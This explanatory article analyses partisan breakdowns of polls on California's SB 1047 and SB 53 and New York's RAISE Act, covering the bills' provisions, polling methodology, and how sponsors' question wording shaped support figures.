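# How Voters of Each Party Viewed California's and New York's Frontier AI Bills

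## What were the three bills, and what can a poll split by party show?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. In 2025, California and New York became the first two American states with laws aimed at the companies that build such models. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a less strict successor, SB 53, a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Democrats wrote all three bills and controlled both state governments throughout.

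Starting in 2024, advocacy groups, a business lobby and research institutions polled the public on these bills. Their estimates of Republican support ranged from 44% to 82%. Opinion may have differed that much from bill to bill, but pollsters also used different question wording and sampling methods, and a poll of ordinary size in a heavily Democratic state reaches few Republicans.

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon built with a model's help, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. The version that passed both houses at the end of August 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered very large models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered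 companies that spent more than $10 million adapting such a model with a large amount of further training.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained. The Attorney General could have sued violators for penalties and damages. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety protocol with those of its peers, so liability would have depended partly on the developer's precautions. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve any changes to the size thresholds and, if the legislature funded it, a public computing cluster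 for research called CalCompute.

SB 1047 changed considerably before it reached Newsom. Earlier drafts created a Frontier Model Division inside state government, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1047*, proposed putting under a new board. As Kohler (2024) recounts in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, later amendments removed the division, kept a nine-member board and gave most enforcement to the Attorney General. They also narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and replaced the original draft's "reasonable assurance" standard for developers with "reasonable care". A July 2024 poll still asked Californians about the division, so its respondents were judging a somewhat stricter bill than the one Newsom vetoed.

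Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, when smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not dispute the bill's aim, and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A voter who wanted AI safety rules could therefore have supported or opposed the veto, and a poll question about safety rules in general does not show which side that voter took.

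### SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had warned that SB 1047 would "stifle innovation", as Kohler notes. In its June 2025 report, the group favored transparency over detailed requirements. Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

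The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must follow that framework, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who work on such risks and report dangers or violations. It sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last days of the session, describes the approach as "very light-touch" and says that legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million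 to $1 million to soften opposition.

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action formally sponsored SB 53. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The bill took effect on 1 January 2026.

### The RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. The legislature passed it in a form closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. As Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) explain in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, that version barred companies from deploying in New York any model that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. It also carried higher fines and a broader duty to report incidents.

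Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to change it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Phillips-Robins and Singer suspect another motive, that the Californian model looked less likely to provoke the industry. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeal the original article and replace it with one that copies much of SB 53.

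New York kept some stricter terms. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a release from the bill's sponsors, lists faster incident reports, larger fines for repeat violations and a dedicated office that developers pay for. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. New Yorkers polled before the December signing were responding to the earlier, stricter bill, or to a pollster's summary of it.

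| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
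| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, 30% for repeats | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |
| Oversight | Attorney General and a new board | Existing agencies | Attorney General and a new office |
| Fate | Vetoed, 29 September 2024 | Signed, 29 September 2025 | Signed, 19 December 2025 |

Illinois had also enacted a frontier AI law by October 2026, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI. In November, New York's new office opened registration for developers, and the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

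### How pollsters split a sample by party

In July 2024, for example, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,000 Californians on SB 1047, presenting arguments on both sides. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reports that 59% supported the bill. That figure is the topline, the result for the whole sample. The crosstab, a table that breaks the result down by group, shows support at 71% among Democrats, 51% among independents and 44% among Republicans.

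In a state like California, a poll's overall result carries little information about Republicans, because a majority overall is possible with almost any level of Republican support. Republicans made up roughly a quarter of this sample, so if their support had been 24% instead of 44%, overall support would have fallen by only five points, to 54%.

Polls differ in whom they sample. A sample of adults includes people who cannot vote, such as noncitizens, while a sample of registered voters excludes them. To sample likely voters, pollsters have to predict who will turn out, using respondents' stated plans or voting records, and they can do this differently. The July poll sampled "California respondents" and reported no screen for registration or turnout, so its results are not strictly results for voters.

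"Republican" can also mean either someone registered with the party or someone who identifies with it. California and New York both let people name a party when they register to vote, and the state records their choice. Party identification is the party a respondent tells an interviewer they belong to or lean towards. The two often match, but some people change their minds without updating their registration. In New York, some people also register with the locally dominant party because only registered members can vote in its primary. A poll that uses registration will therefore count somewhat different people as Republicans than one that uses identification.

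Pollsters also differ in how they count leaners, people who first answer "independent" but say, when pressed, that they feel closer to one party. Some pollsters count them with that party and others count them as independents. In the July poll, independents were about 27% of the weighted sample, which is more than pollsters usually find after moving leaners out, so leaners were probably still counted among them. If 10 of those 27 points were Republican leaners who backed the bill at the independents' average rate of 51%, counting them as Republicans would raise Republican support from 44% to 46%. Differences in how pollsters count leaners therefore can't alone explain a range from 44% to 82%.

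Pollsters can draw a sample from an opt-in web panel or from the voter file. An opt-in web panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. The July poll used such panels. The voter file is the state's list of registered voters, and pollsters pick names from it at random and contact those people by phone, text or mail. Random selection gives everyone on the file a known chance of being chosen, and the file also shows each person's party registration and which elections they voted in. But most people a pollster contacts never answer. The more basic problem with opt-in panels is that nobody knows how their members differ from everyone else in ways that bear on the question. For instance, people who take online surveys for money might feel differently about technology.

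Pollsters try to correct both kinds of sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily than others until the sample matches the population on chosen traits. Weighting cannot correct for traits the pollster leaves out. For the July poll, the pollster weighted by education, gender, race, survey engagement and the 2020 election result. Weighting by the election result sets the balance of past Biden and Trump voters in advance, so the poll's partisan makeup partly reflects the pollster's target.

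Weighting also reduces precision. In a hypothetical sample of 100 people with 80 college graduates, drawn from a population that is half graduates, each graduate gets a weight of 0.625 and each nongraduate a weight of 2.5. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample with the same precision, by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 10,000 / 156.25 = 64, which is below 100 because the 20 nongraduates now account for half the result. The resulting correction can be small. In the Future of Life Institute crosstabs, 63% of graduates and 56% of nongraduates supported SB 1047, so reweighting this sample would move support only from about 62% to about 60%.

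### How far chance could move the Republican figure

A poll's margin of error is the range around the true figure within which a result would fall, by convention 95 times in 100, if sampling chance were the only source of error. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people and a result near 50%, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or 3.1 points. The July poll's margin was 5.2 points, probably because the pollster had allowed for heavy weighting. A simple random sample with that margin would have (0.98 / 0.052)², or about 355, people. By this measure, weighting reduced the poll's effective sample size by nearly two thirds.

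The published tables give percentages for each party but not how many of those 355 were Republicans. The party shares can be estimated from the toplines, because each topline is an average of the three party figures, weighted by party size. Shares of 48% Democrats, 27% independents and 25% Republicans fit well. On support for the bill they give 0.48 × 71 + 0.27 × 51 + 0.25 × 44 = 58.9, against a published 59. On whether Newsom should sign it they give 52.0, against a published 52. A quarter is therefore a reasonable assumption for the Republican share after weighting, but the number of Republicans who took the survey could have been higher or lower.

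If weighting reduced the effective sample size evenly across parties, the effective number of Republicans was a quarter of 355, or about 90. The margin of error on each Republican percentage is then about ±10 points, so a reported 44% could reflect a true figure anywhere from about 34% to 54%.

Republicans in the poll supported the bill by 44% to 33%, with the rest unsure. The margin of error is wider for a lead than for a single percentage, because one respondent switching from support to opposition changes the lead by two respondents. For this lead, it is 1.96 × √((0.44 + 0.33 − 0.11²) / 90), or about 18 points, so the true lead could have been anywhere from about 29 points in favor to 7 points against. If Republicans were evenly divided, a sample of this size would still show a gap of 11 points or more in either direction nearly one time in four.

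This result depends somewhat on the assumption about weighting. If the poll had included a simple random sample of 250 Republicans, with no precision lost to weighting, the margin of error on the lead would have been 10.8 points, just below the lead of 11.

The same poll gives much stronger evidence of a party gap, meaning Democratic support minus Republican support. The gap was 27 points, with a margin of about 12 based on effective samples of about 170 Democrats and 90 Republicans, so chance is a poor explanation for it. A reader can be fairly confident that Californian Democrats liked the bill, as this poll described it, a good deal more than Republicans did, but can't tell whether more Republicans supported it than opposed it. A poll with the same weighting and the same share of Republicans would have needed about 2,700 respondents to establish an 11-point lead among Republicans at the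 95% level. All these margins cover only sampling chance, and because the panel is opt-in, they are valid only if its members, after weighting, answer as a random sample would.

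## What did each party's voters say about SB 1047?

Five polls broke down their results on SB 1047 by party. In all five, support was 9 to 27 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Republican support ranged from 44% to 73% and was above half in four of the polls.

Supporters of the bill were involved in all five polls. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which ran the July 2024 poll described above, was responsible for three, and two of the bill's sponsors paid for the other two. A critic of the bill helped write the questions for one of AIPI's polls. The California Chamber of Commerce and a group of universities also polled Californians on SB 1047, but their published summaries give results only for the full sample, not by party.

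### The polls in date order

The earliest poll predates SB 1047. In September 2023, Wiener introduced SB 294, an outline of the law he planned to write. On 25 and 26 October, AIPI and Encode Justice, a youth group that later sponsored SB 1047, surveyed 1,105 people in California through web panels. According to AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, 74% thought AI companies should have to test and certify powerful models, and 7% disagreed. Agreement was 76% among both Democrats and Republicans, and 68% among independents. The question covered only this one requirement, so the result doesn't show that the two parties' voters would have supported SB 294 as a whole equally. Sampling error alone could also have hidden a gap of up to about 9 points in either direction.

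David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found that 82% of Democrats and 73% of both independents and Republicans supported a proposal with SB 1047's main features. Overall, 77% of respondents supported it, and 55% of respondents supported it "strongly". After the pollster gave respondents more information about the provisions, overall support rose to 82%, with gains of a few points in each party. The Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned the poll from David Binder Research, which works for campaigns and advocacy groups. The firm surveyed 800 likely voters from 18 to 22 May 2024. It chose them from the voter file by their past turnout and reached them by phone, email and text, in English and Spanish.

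This is the only poll with party figures for California that used the voter file. It has the highest Republican support and the narrowest gap between the parties, 9 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. If the sample had about 350 Democrats and 200 Republicans, the margin of error on the gap would be about 7 points before any increase from weighting.

AIPI's poll of 9 July found the lowest Republican support, 44%, and the widest gap, 27 points. The institute's announcement, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, leads with 59% support overall and says support was "even higher among Democrats (71%) and independents (51%)", although 51% is lower than 59%. It omits the 44% figure, and its only Republican number is the 66% who backed safety measures for advanced models.

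In the Future of Life Institute's July crosstabs, support for SB 1047 differed more by party than by any other trait. The gap was 3 points between women and men, 4 points across age groups and 6 points between tech workers and everyone else. White respondents were 18 points more supportive than Black respondents, but that difference is very uncertain because a Californian sample of 1,000 contains few Black respondents.

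AIPI asked about the bill in several other ways in July, and Republicans answered fairly consistently. They wanted their state legislators to vote for it, 39% to 25%, and Newsom to sign it, 38% to 28%. Democrats favored signing by 66% to 7% and independents by 40% to 13%. Asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, only 23% of Republicans chose "too aggressive" and 53% chose "just right". The question had no "not sure" option, so people without a view may have picked the middle answer, which could explain why these results look much more favorable to the bill than the 44% who supported it.

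A month later, on 4 and 5 August, AIPI surveyed 1,000 California voters online. It published the results in *Poll*, a release arguing against changes that Anthropic had proposed to the bill. Voters supported the bill by 65% to 25%, with 72% of Democrats, 62% of independents and 57% of Republicans in favor. When it came to the arguments, 78% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 60% of independents sided with the bill's supporters.

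The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, got a very different result at almost the same time. Its pollster, Bold Decision, interviewed 1,005 likely voters online from 9 to 12 August, using a question that emphasized costs to startups. It found that 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The memo gives no party split, so the poll doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to that description. Later in August, AIPI found 70% overall support.

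After the legislature passed the bill, Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor, paid YouGov to poll 1,136 registered voters across the country from 11 to 13 September. Its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) found 78% support overall, with 85% among Democrats, 77% among independents and 71% among Republicans. This poll has by far the largest Republican sample, a weighted 539 people, with a margin of error of about 4 points. But the sample is nationwide, and Republicans in California may view the bill differently. The figure for independents has a margin of about 13 points because there were only 49 of them, probably because YouGov grouped people who lean toward a party with that party's voters.

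AIPI surveyed 1,018 likely Californian voters on 13 and 14 September. Its director, Daniel Colson, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, voters supported the bill by 62% to 25%. Support was 68% among Democrats, 58% among independents and 53% among Republicans. When respondents weighed a longer set of arguments, Democrats sided with supporters by 61% to 24% and Republicans by 46% to 35%.

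The last poll before the veto came from researchers at the University of Southern California (USC), California State University, Long Beach and Cal Poly Pomona. They surveyed 1,685 likely voters from 12 to 25 September. USC's *State poll* (2024) reports that 56.9% supported the bill and 14.7% opposed it. This is the only statewide poll of SB 1047 by researchers with no stake in the bill, but it lacks a party split. In the five polls with party figures, Republican support was between 4 and 15 points below overall support. If the same was true in this poll, between 42% and 53% of Republicans supported the bill. That is a guess based on polls that asked different questions, but it suggests that support above 70% is unusual among Californian Republicans.

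The Latino Community Foundation (2024) and the firm BSP Research interviewed 902 Latino voters in California, online and by telephone. Support for SB 1047 was 75%, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The respondents preferred Kamala Harris to Donald Trump by 60% to 28%, so the result mostly reflects the views of non-Republican voters. In AIPI's July poll, 60% of Latino respondents supported the bill.

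The table shows each poll's support in percent and party gap in points. The last column is a rough margin of error for the Republican figure. For the Californian polls, it is based on the pollster's margin for the whole sample, to allow for weighting, and on the assumption that a quarter of the sample was Republican, as in July.

| Dates | Sponsor (pollster) | Sample | All | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | Party gap | Margin on Rep. figure |
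|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 Oct. 2023 (SB 294, testing duty only) | Encode Justice and AIPI | 1,105 Californians | 74 | 76 | 68 | 76 | 0 | ±8 |
| 18–22 May 2024 | Center for AI Safety (David Binder Research) | 800 likely voters | 77 | 82 | 73 | 73 | 9 | ±6 |
| 9 July 2024 | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | 59 | 71 | 51 | 44 | 27 | ±10 |
| 4–5 Aug. 2024 | AIPI | 1,000 voters | 65 | 72 | 62 | 57 | 15 | ±10 |
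| 9–12 Aug. 2024 | California Chamber of Commerce (Bold Decision) | 1,005 likely voters | 28 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Later in Aug. 2024 | AIPI | Californians | 70 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 11–13 Sept. 2024 | Economic Security Project Action (YouGov) | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 78 | 85 | 77 | 71 | 14 | ±4 |
| 12–25 Sept. 2024 | CSU Long Beach with USC and Cal Poly Pomona | 1,685 likely voters | 57 | – | – | – | – | – |
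| 13–14 Sept. 2024 | AIPI, with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely voters | 62 | 68 | 58 | 53 | 15 | ±7 |

### Did Republican support grow over the summer?

In AIPI's polls, Republican support for SB 1047 rose from 44% in July to 57% in August, then slipped to 53% in September. The main amendments softening the bill could not have caused the rise, because Wiener made them on 15 August, ten days after AIPI finished the August poll.

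Chance could explain the whole 13-point rise, since the margin of error on the difference between the July and August figures is about 14 points. AIPI also seems to have reached people in August who were readier to give an opinion of any kind. Overall opposition rose too, from 20% to 25%, while the share without an opinion fell from 22% to about 10%, and support for each provision rose by around 10 points. In July, Republicans who took a side supported the bill by 57% to 43%. If 90% of Republicans had taken a side in that ratio, their support would have been 51%, so fewer undecided answers could account for about half the rise.

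It therefore seems reasonable to treat the three AIPI polls as rough measurements of the same thing. Weighting their Republican results by effective sample sizes of about 90, 100 and 200 gives an average of (90 × 44 + 100 × 57 + 200 × 53) / 390, or 52%, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

That average is around 20 points below the Republican figures from David Binder Research and YouGov, a difference too large to be due to chance. Those two pollsters described the bill in nearly identical words and gave no arguments against it, whereas AIPI included opponents' arguments in at least its July and September questions. Democratic support varied less between pollsters, from 68% to 85%.

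The party gap was more stable than the level of support. It was between 9 and 15 points in every poll of SB 1047 except July's, where it was 27. The gap was larger than its margin of error in AIPI's August and September polls and in the YouGov poll.

The YouGov poll also suggests that undecided Republicans leaned against the bill. On the first question, 71% of Republicans supported it, 17% opposed it and 12% were unsure. YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no "not sure" option, and Republicans split 71% to 29%. On net, everyone who had been unsure moved to rejection. Among Democrats, 85% supported the bill on the first question and 90% chose signing on the second. The party gap therefore grew from 14 points to 19, and polls that allow "not sure" will tend to show a slightly smaller gap than polls that don't.

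### Which provisions did Republicans like?

In July, AIPI asked about eight parts of the bill separately. The results below are from the Future of Life Institute crosstabs, with the percentage in support first and the percentage opposed second.

| Provision | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown capability | 79–3 | 67–9 | 70–8 | 9 |
| Safety measures against hazardous capabilities | 83–1 | 66–9 | 66–9 | 17 |
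| Cybersecurity, testing, safety protocols and risk management | 83–6 | 61–12 | 66–13 | 17 |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 80–3 | 60–18 | 63–12 | 17 |
| Tests for whether a model could cause catastrophic harm | 75–9 | 59–13 | 59–13 | 16 |
| Cloud providers must track who builds models | 70–5 | 47–15 | 49–17 | 21 |
| Public cloud computing platform | 64–6 | 43–16 | 46–15 | 18 |
| Frontier Model Division | 68–4 | 43–20 | 36–23 | 32 |

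Every provision had more Republican supporters than opponents, and clear majorities supported five of them, but only 44% of Republicans supported the bill as a whole. A third opposed the bill, though no single provision drew opposition from more than 23%. So at least one Republican in ten opposed the bill without opposing its least popular part, the Frontier Model Division. One likely reason the bill polled worse than its provisions is that the question about the whole bill included arguments against it, while the questions about provisions, such as an emergency shutdown switch, described them without mentioning drawbacks.

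AIPI's release lists overall support for mandatory tests at 73%, but the crosstabs show 67%. The crosstabs show 73% for emergency shutdown, so the institute may have copied the wrong line.

The crosstab figure can be compared with the SB 294 poll from nine months earlier. Democratic support for testing barely changed, from 76% to 75%, but Republican support fell from 76% to 59%. The Republican drop exceeds its margin of error of about 13 points, so Republicans may have become less supportive of the idea after it became part of a real bill by a Democratic senator. However, the two questions covered different duties. In 2023 companies would have had to "test and certify" powerful models, and in 2024 they would have had to test large ones for catastrophic capabilities. Republican support could have been lower in 2024 because Republicans found the second idea less convincing, even if none had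 changed their minds about the first.

Independents and Republicans differed mainly over the bill as a whole and the new regulator it would create, and much less over what AI companies should have to do. On seven of the eight provisions, independents' support was equal to that of Republicans or a few points lower. The exception was the regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which 43% of independents and 36% of Republicans supported. Independents were also more favorable toward the bill as a whole, by 51% to 44%, and half of them sided with the supporters' arguments, compared with 42% of Republicans.

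### Company duties and new state bodies

Republicans may have accepted duties on companies more readily than new state bodies, and the results for the Frontier Model Division support this reading well. Support for the first five provisions in the table, all duties on developers, averaged 80% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. Support for the division was 12 points lower than that among Democrats and 29 points lower among Republicans.

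The contrast is sharper among people who took a side. In that group, 94% of Democrats backed the division, about the same as for the five duties, while 61% of Republicans backed it, compared with an average of about 86% for the duties. The effective sample had only about 90 Republicans, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Testing, the least popular of the five duties, still had 23 points more Republican support than the division.

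Two other provisions fit the reading less well. Only 49% of Republicans supported making cloud providers track who builds AI models, fewer than supported any of the five duties on developers, even though this is also a duty on companies and creates no new agency. Republicans with a view supported a public computing platform by three to one, even though it is a state program. The party gap on the platform was 18 points, close to the gaps on safety measures and liability. Support for the platform was lower than support for the duties in both parties, by 19 points among Republicans and 16 among Democrats.

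Unfamiliarity may explain part of this pattern. Among Republicans, 34% were unsure about tracking by cloud providers, 39% about the platform and 41% about the division, compared with between 21% and 29% on the five duties. Someone who knows nothing about AI can easily have an opinion on whether a company should pay for a catastrophe it causes. A public cloud platform is harder to judge without knowing what cloud computing is. Unfamiliarity would lower support in every party, as happened with the platform, but it can't explain why Republicans supported the division so much less than Democrats did.

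YouGov's national poll gives better evidence of resistance to a public computing center. YouGov first asked whether Newsom should sign the bill, then told respondents that the bill would also create a "publicly owned and operated" center for AI developers and researchers, and asked again. Support for signing fell from 71% to 59% among Republicans, from 77% to 70% among independents, and from 90% to 85% among Democrats. The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 19 points to 26.

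Because the same people answered both questions, a 12-point drop among 539 Republicans is far larger than chance would produce. The share strongly in favor of signing fell by 14 points among Republicans and by 11 among Democrats. Many of the Democrats who no longer strongly favored signing still favored it, whereas the share of Republicans opposed to signing rose from 29% to 41%.

YouGov had no comparison group that heard about a different provision, so this is not a clean experiment. Any extra detail might have reduced support for the bill, and respondents may have taken the repeated question as a hint to reconsider. But neither effect would obviously be more than twice as large among Republicans as among Democrats. The phrase "publicly owned and operated" may have mattered, because it makes government ownership clearer than AIPI's "public cloud computing platform" did. The forced choice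 probably mattered too, since 39% of Republicans in July said they were unsure about the platform, while YouGov's respondents had to choose for or against signing.

Comparisons between polls give the reading little support. The wording of the September question that Ball helped write included that the bill would "create a new state board to regulate these AI models", and 53% of Republicans supported the bill. The July question mentioned no state body, and 44% of Republicans supported the bill. If a new regulator were a decisive objection for Republicans, their support should have been lower in September, but the two polls differed in so many other ways that those differences could easily have hidden a moderate effect.

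Republicans also did not seem to mind state enforcement itself. David Binder Research and YouGov both told respondents that California's Attorney General could hold companies accountable, and more than 70% of Republicans still supported the proposal. Republicans may have objected more to creating a new office, such as the Frontier Model Division, than to giving an existing official power over AI companies, but no pollster asked them to choose between the two.

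There is some evidence that Republicans were more broadly reluctant to have California regulate AI. In July, AIPI asked whether the state should lead on regulation or avoid harsh rules that could drive companies away. Democrats chose leading by 71% to 11% and independents by 48% to 14%. Among Republicans, 38% wanted California to lead, 29% wanted it to avoid harsh regulation and 32% were unsure. The 33-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in support for leading is about as wide as their gap on the division. Even so, more Republicans in the poll chose leading than the alternative, though the sample was too small to show which view was more common among Republicans overall.

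That question combined two issues, whether AI needs strict rules and whether California should write them. A Republican who wanted Congress to act had no suitable answer to choose. Other pollsters offered federal regulation as a separate answer but published only overall results, not results by party. In the September AIPI poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI. Bold Decision (2024) found that 51% of likely voters thought AI policy was best set at the federal level and 25% at the state level. Support for federal rules was high enough that it must have included many Democrats, who are the largest group in any Californian sample.

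## How did sponsors' wording shape the results?

In early August 2024, AIPI and the California Chamber of Commerce's pollster, Bold Decision, asked Californians about the same draft of SB 1047 within nine days. AIPI found 65% support and Bold Decision found 28%. Each surveyed about 1,000 voters online, so the margin of error on the 37-point difference is about 6 points. Different panels might account for a few more points. Most of the difference probably came from what respondents read before they answered.

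### What respondents read

Few voters follow state AI bills closely, so most respondents had to rely on the pollster's description. The table shows the main question from each of five polls.

| Poll (2024) | What the bill would do | Harms named | Objections given | Answers | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Make companies test powerful AI before release and add safeguards, with enforcement by the Attorney General | Disrupted financial system, power grid shutdown, biological weapons | None | Support or oppose | 77% |
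| AIPI, July | Require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they took too few precautions | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Less innovation, red tape, departing companies, harm to small and open-source developers, "fear mongering" | Support, oppose, not sure | 59% |
| Bold Decision, August | Create a state agency to determine how companies can develop AI, and fine startups that disobey | None | Large fines, burdensome rules, lost investment and jobs | Five-point scale with "neutral" | 28% |
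| YouGov, September | Nearly the same as David Binder Research | Same as David Binder Research | None | Support, oppose, not sure | 78% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | Require safety protocols, audits and certification, create a state board, and let the Attorney General sue | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Concentration of power in the AI industry, harm to open-source AI | Support or oppose | 62% |

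David Binder Research gave respondents three frightening examples and no reason to oppose the bill. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024), a paper about AI surveys, lists acquiescence bias among their known problems. This is the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever they really think. A respondent with no view of AI regulation had little reason to say no to testing for biological weapons.

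AIPI's July question included arguments from both sides, but they weren't equally appealing. Supporters warned of weapons and cyberattacks. Opponents raised practical concerns about red tape and companies leaving, but they also accused the other side of "fear mongering", which might put off respondents who shared those concerns. Other wording helped the opponents. Respondents heard that laws like this would hit small developers hardest, but not that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

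The Chamber's pollster, Bold Decision, primed respondents for its question on SB 1047 by first telling them that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). That is a remarkable number of jobs for a state with about 18 million on payrolls. Bold Decision then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% called it very or somewhat important. In the next question, respondents read that SB 1047 could drive investment and jobs out of the state. They did not read what the bill was meant to prevent or any argument from its supporters.

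Ball and AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote their question after critics objected to earlier polls. They dropped the accusation of fear mongering and mentioned the new state board. They also put the opponents' case before the supporters', reversing July's order. According to AIPI, opponents in this version worried that the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry, particularly by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify).

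The result was 62% to 25%, almost the same as AIPI's 65% to 25% in August. Ball's involvement therefore makes it less likely that AIPI's earlier majorities came from caricaturing the opposition. This evidence is limited, because Ball helped with the questions and AIPI still used its usual web panels and weights. Respondents also read different objections from the Chamber's, about open-source AI and concentrated power rather than fines or lost jobs. Later in the same poll, they read that the bill could burden startups, and only 48% sided with its supporters. But that question also named well-known people on each side, so the lower figure can't be attributed to the argument about startups.

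### Did the descriptions match the bill?

Denise Davis, a Chamber spokesperson, told Garrison Lovely, who reported the dispute in The American Prospect, that the wording of Bold Decision's question came directly from the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. The version current during the poll, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 3 July, supports parts of her defense.

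The bill would have created two new state bodies, a Board of Frontier Models and a Frontier Model Division under it. Developers would have written their own safety protocols and would only have had to "consider" the division's guidance, so the division would not have determined how companies could develop AI. The regulations the bill required the division to write concerned which models were large enough to fall under the law.

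The wording was roughly right about the size of the fines. Fines were capped at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for repeat violations. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, that meant up to about $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. A first fine could reach $20 million only for a model that cost at least $200 million, although a court could also have awarded damages.

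The claim that "small startup companies" would pay these fines was misleading. A company that spends $100 million on computing power for one model might be a startup, but few people would call it small. The July draft also covered companies that further trained a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much further training would cost about $30 million, which most small firms couldn't afford. Legislators later added a $10 million minimum.

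Bold Decision's wording was furthest from the bill's text when it told respondents that companies would pay if they didn't "implement orders from state bureaucrats". The division had no power to order a developer to do anything. The Attorney General would have had to sue, and a court would have decided whether the company had broken the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise described the Attorney General as the bill's enforcer.

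Supporters' descriptions mostly erred the other way, by leaving out things that some voters might dislike. The bill already included the Frontier Model Division in spring 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but David Binder Research didn't mention it. YouGov reused the firm's text in September and didn't mention the board that remained in the final bill. Newsom's veto message described that board as a state entity that would oversee the development of large models. Republicans liked the division least of the eight provisions in AIPI's July poll, so these omissions may have raised Republican support in particular.

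AIPI's July question made the bill sound milder in another way. Respondents read that developers would be liable if their models caused catastrophic harm, but the July draft would also have let the Attorney General seek a fine from a developer that failed to comply, before any harm occurred. AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports that 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm, while 17% preferred liability only after a catastrophe. Those answers suggest that the bill would not have lost many supporters if the July question had described it more fully.

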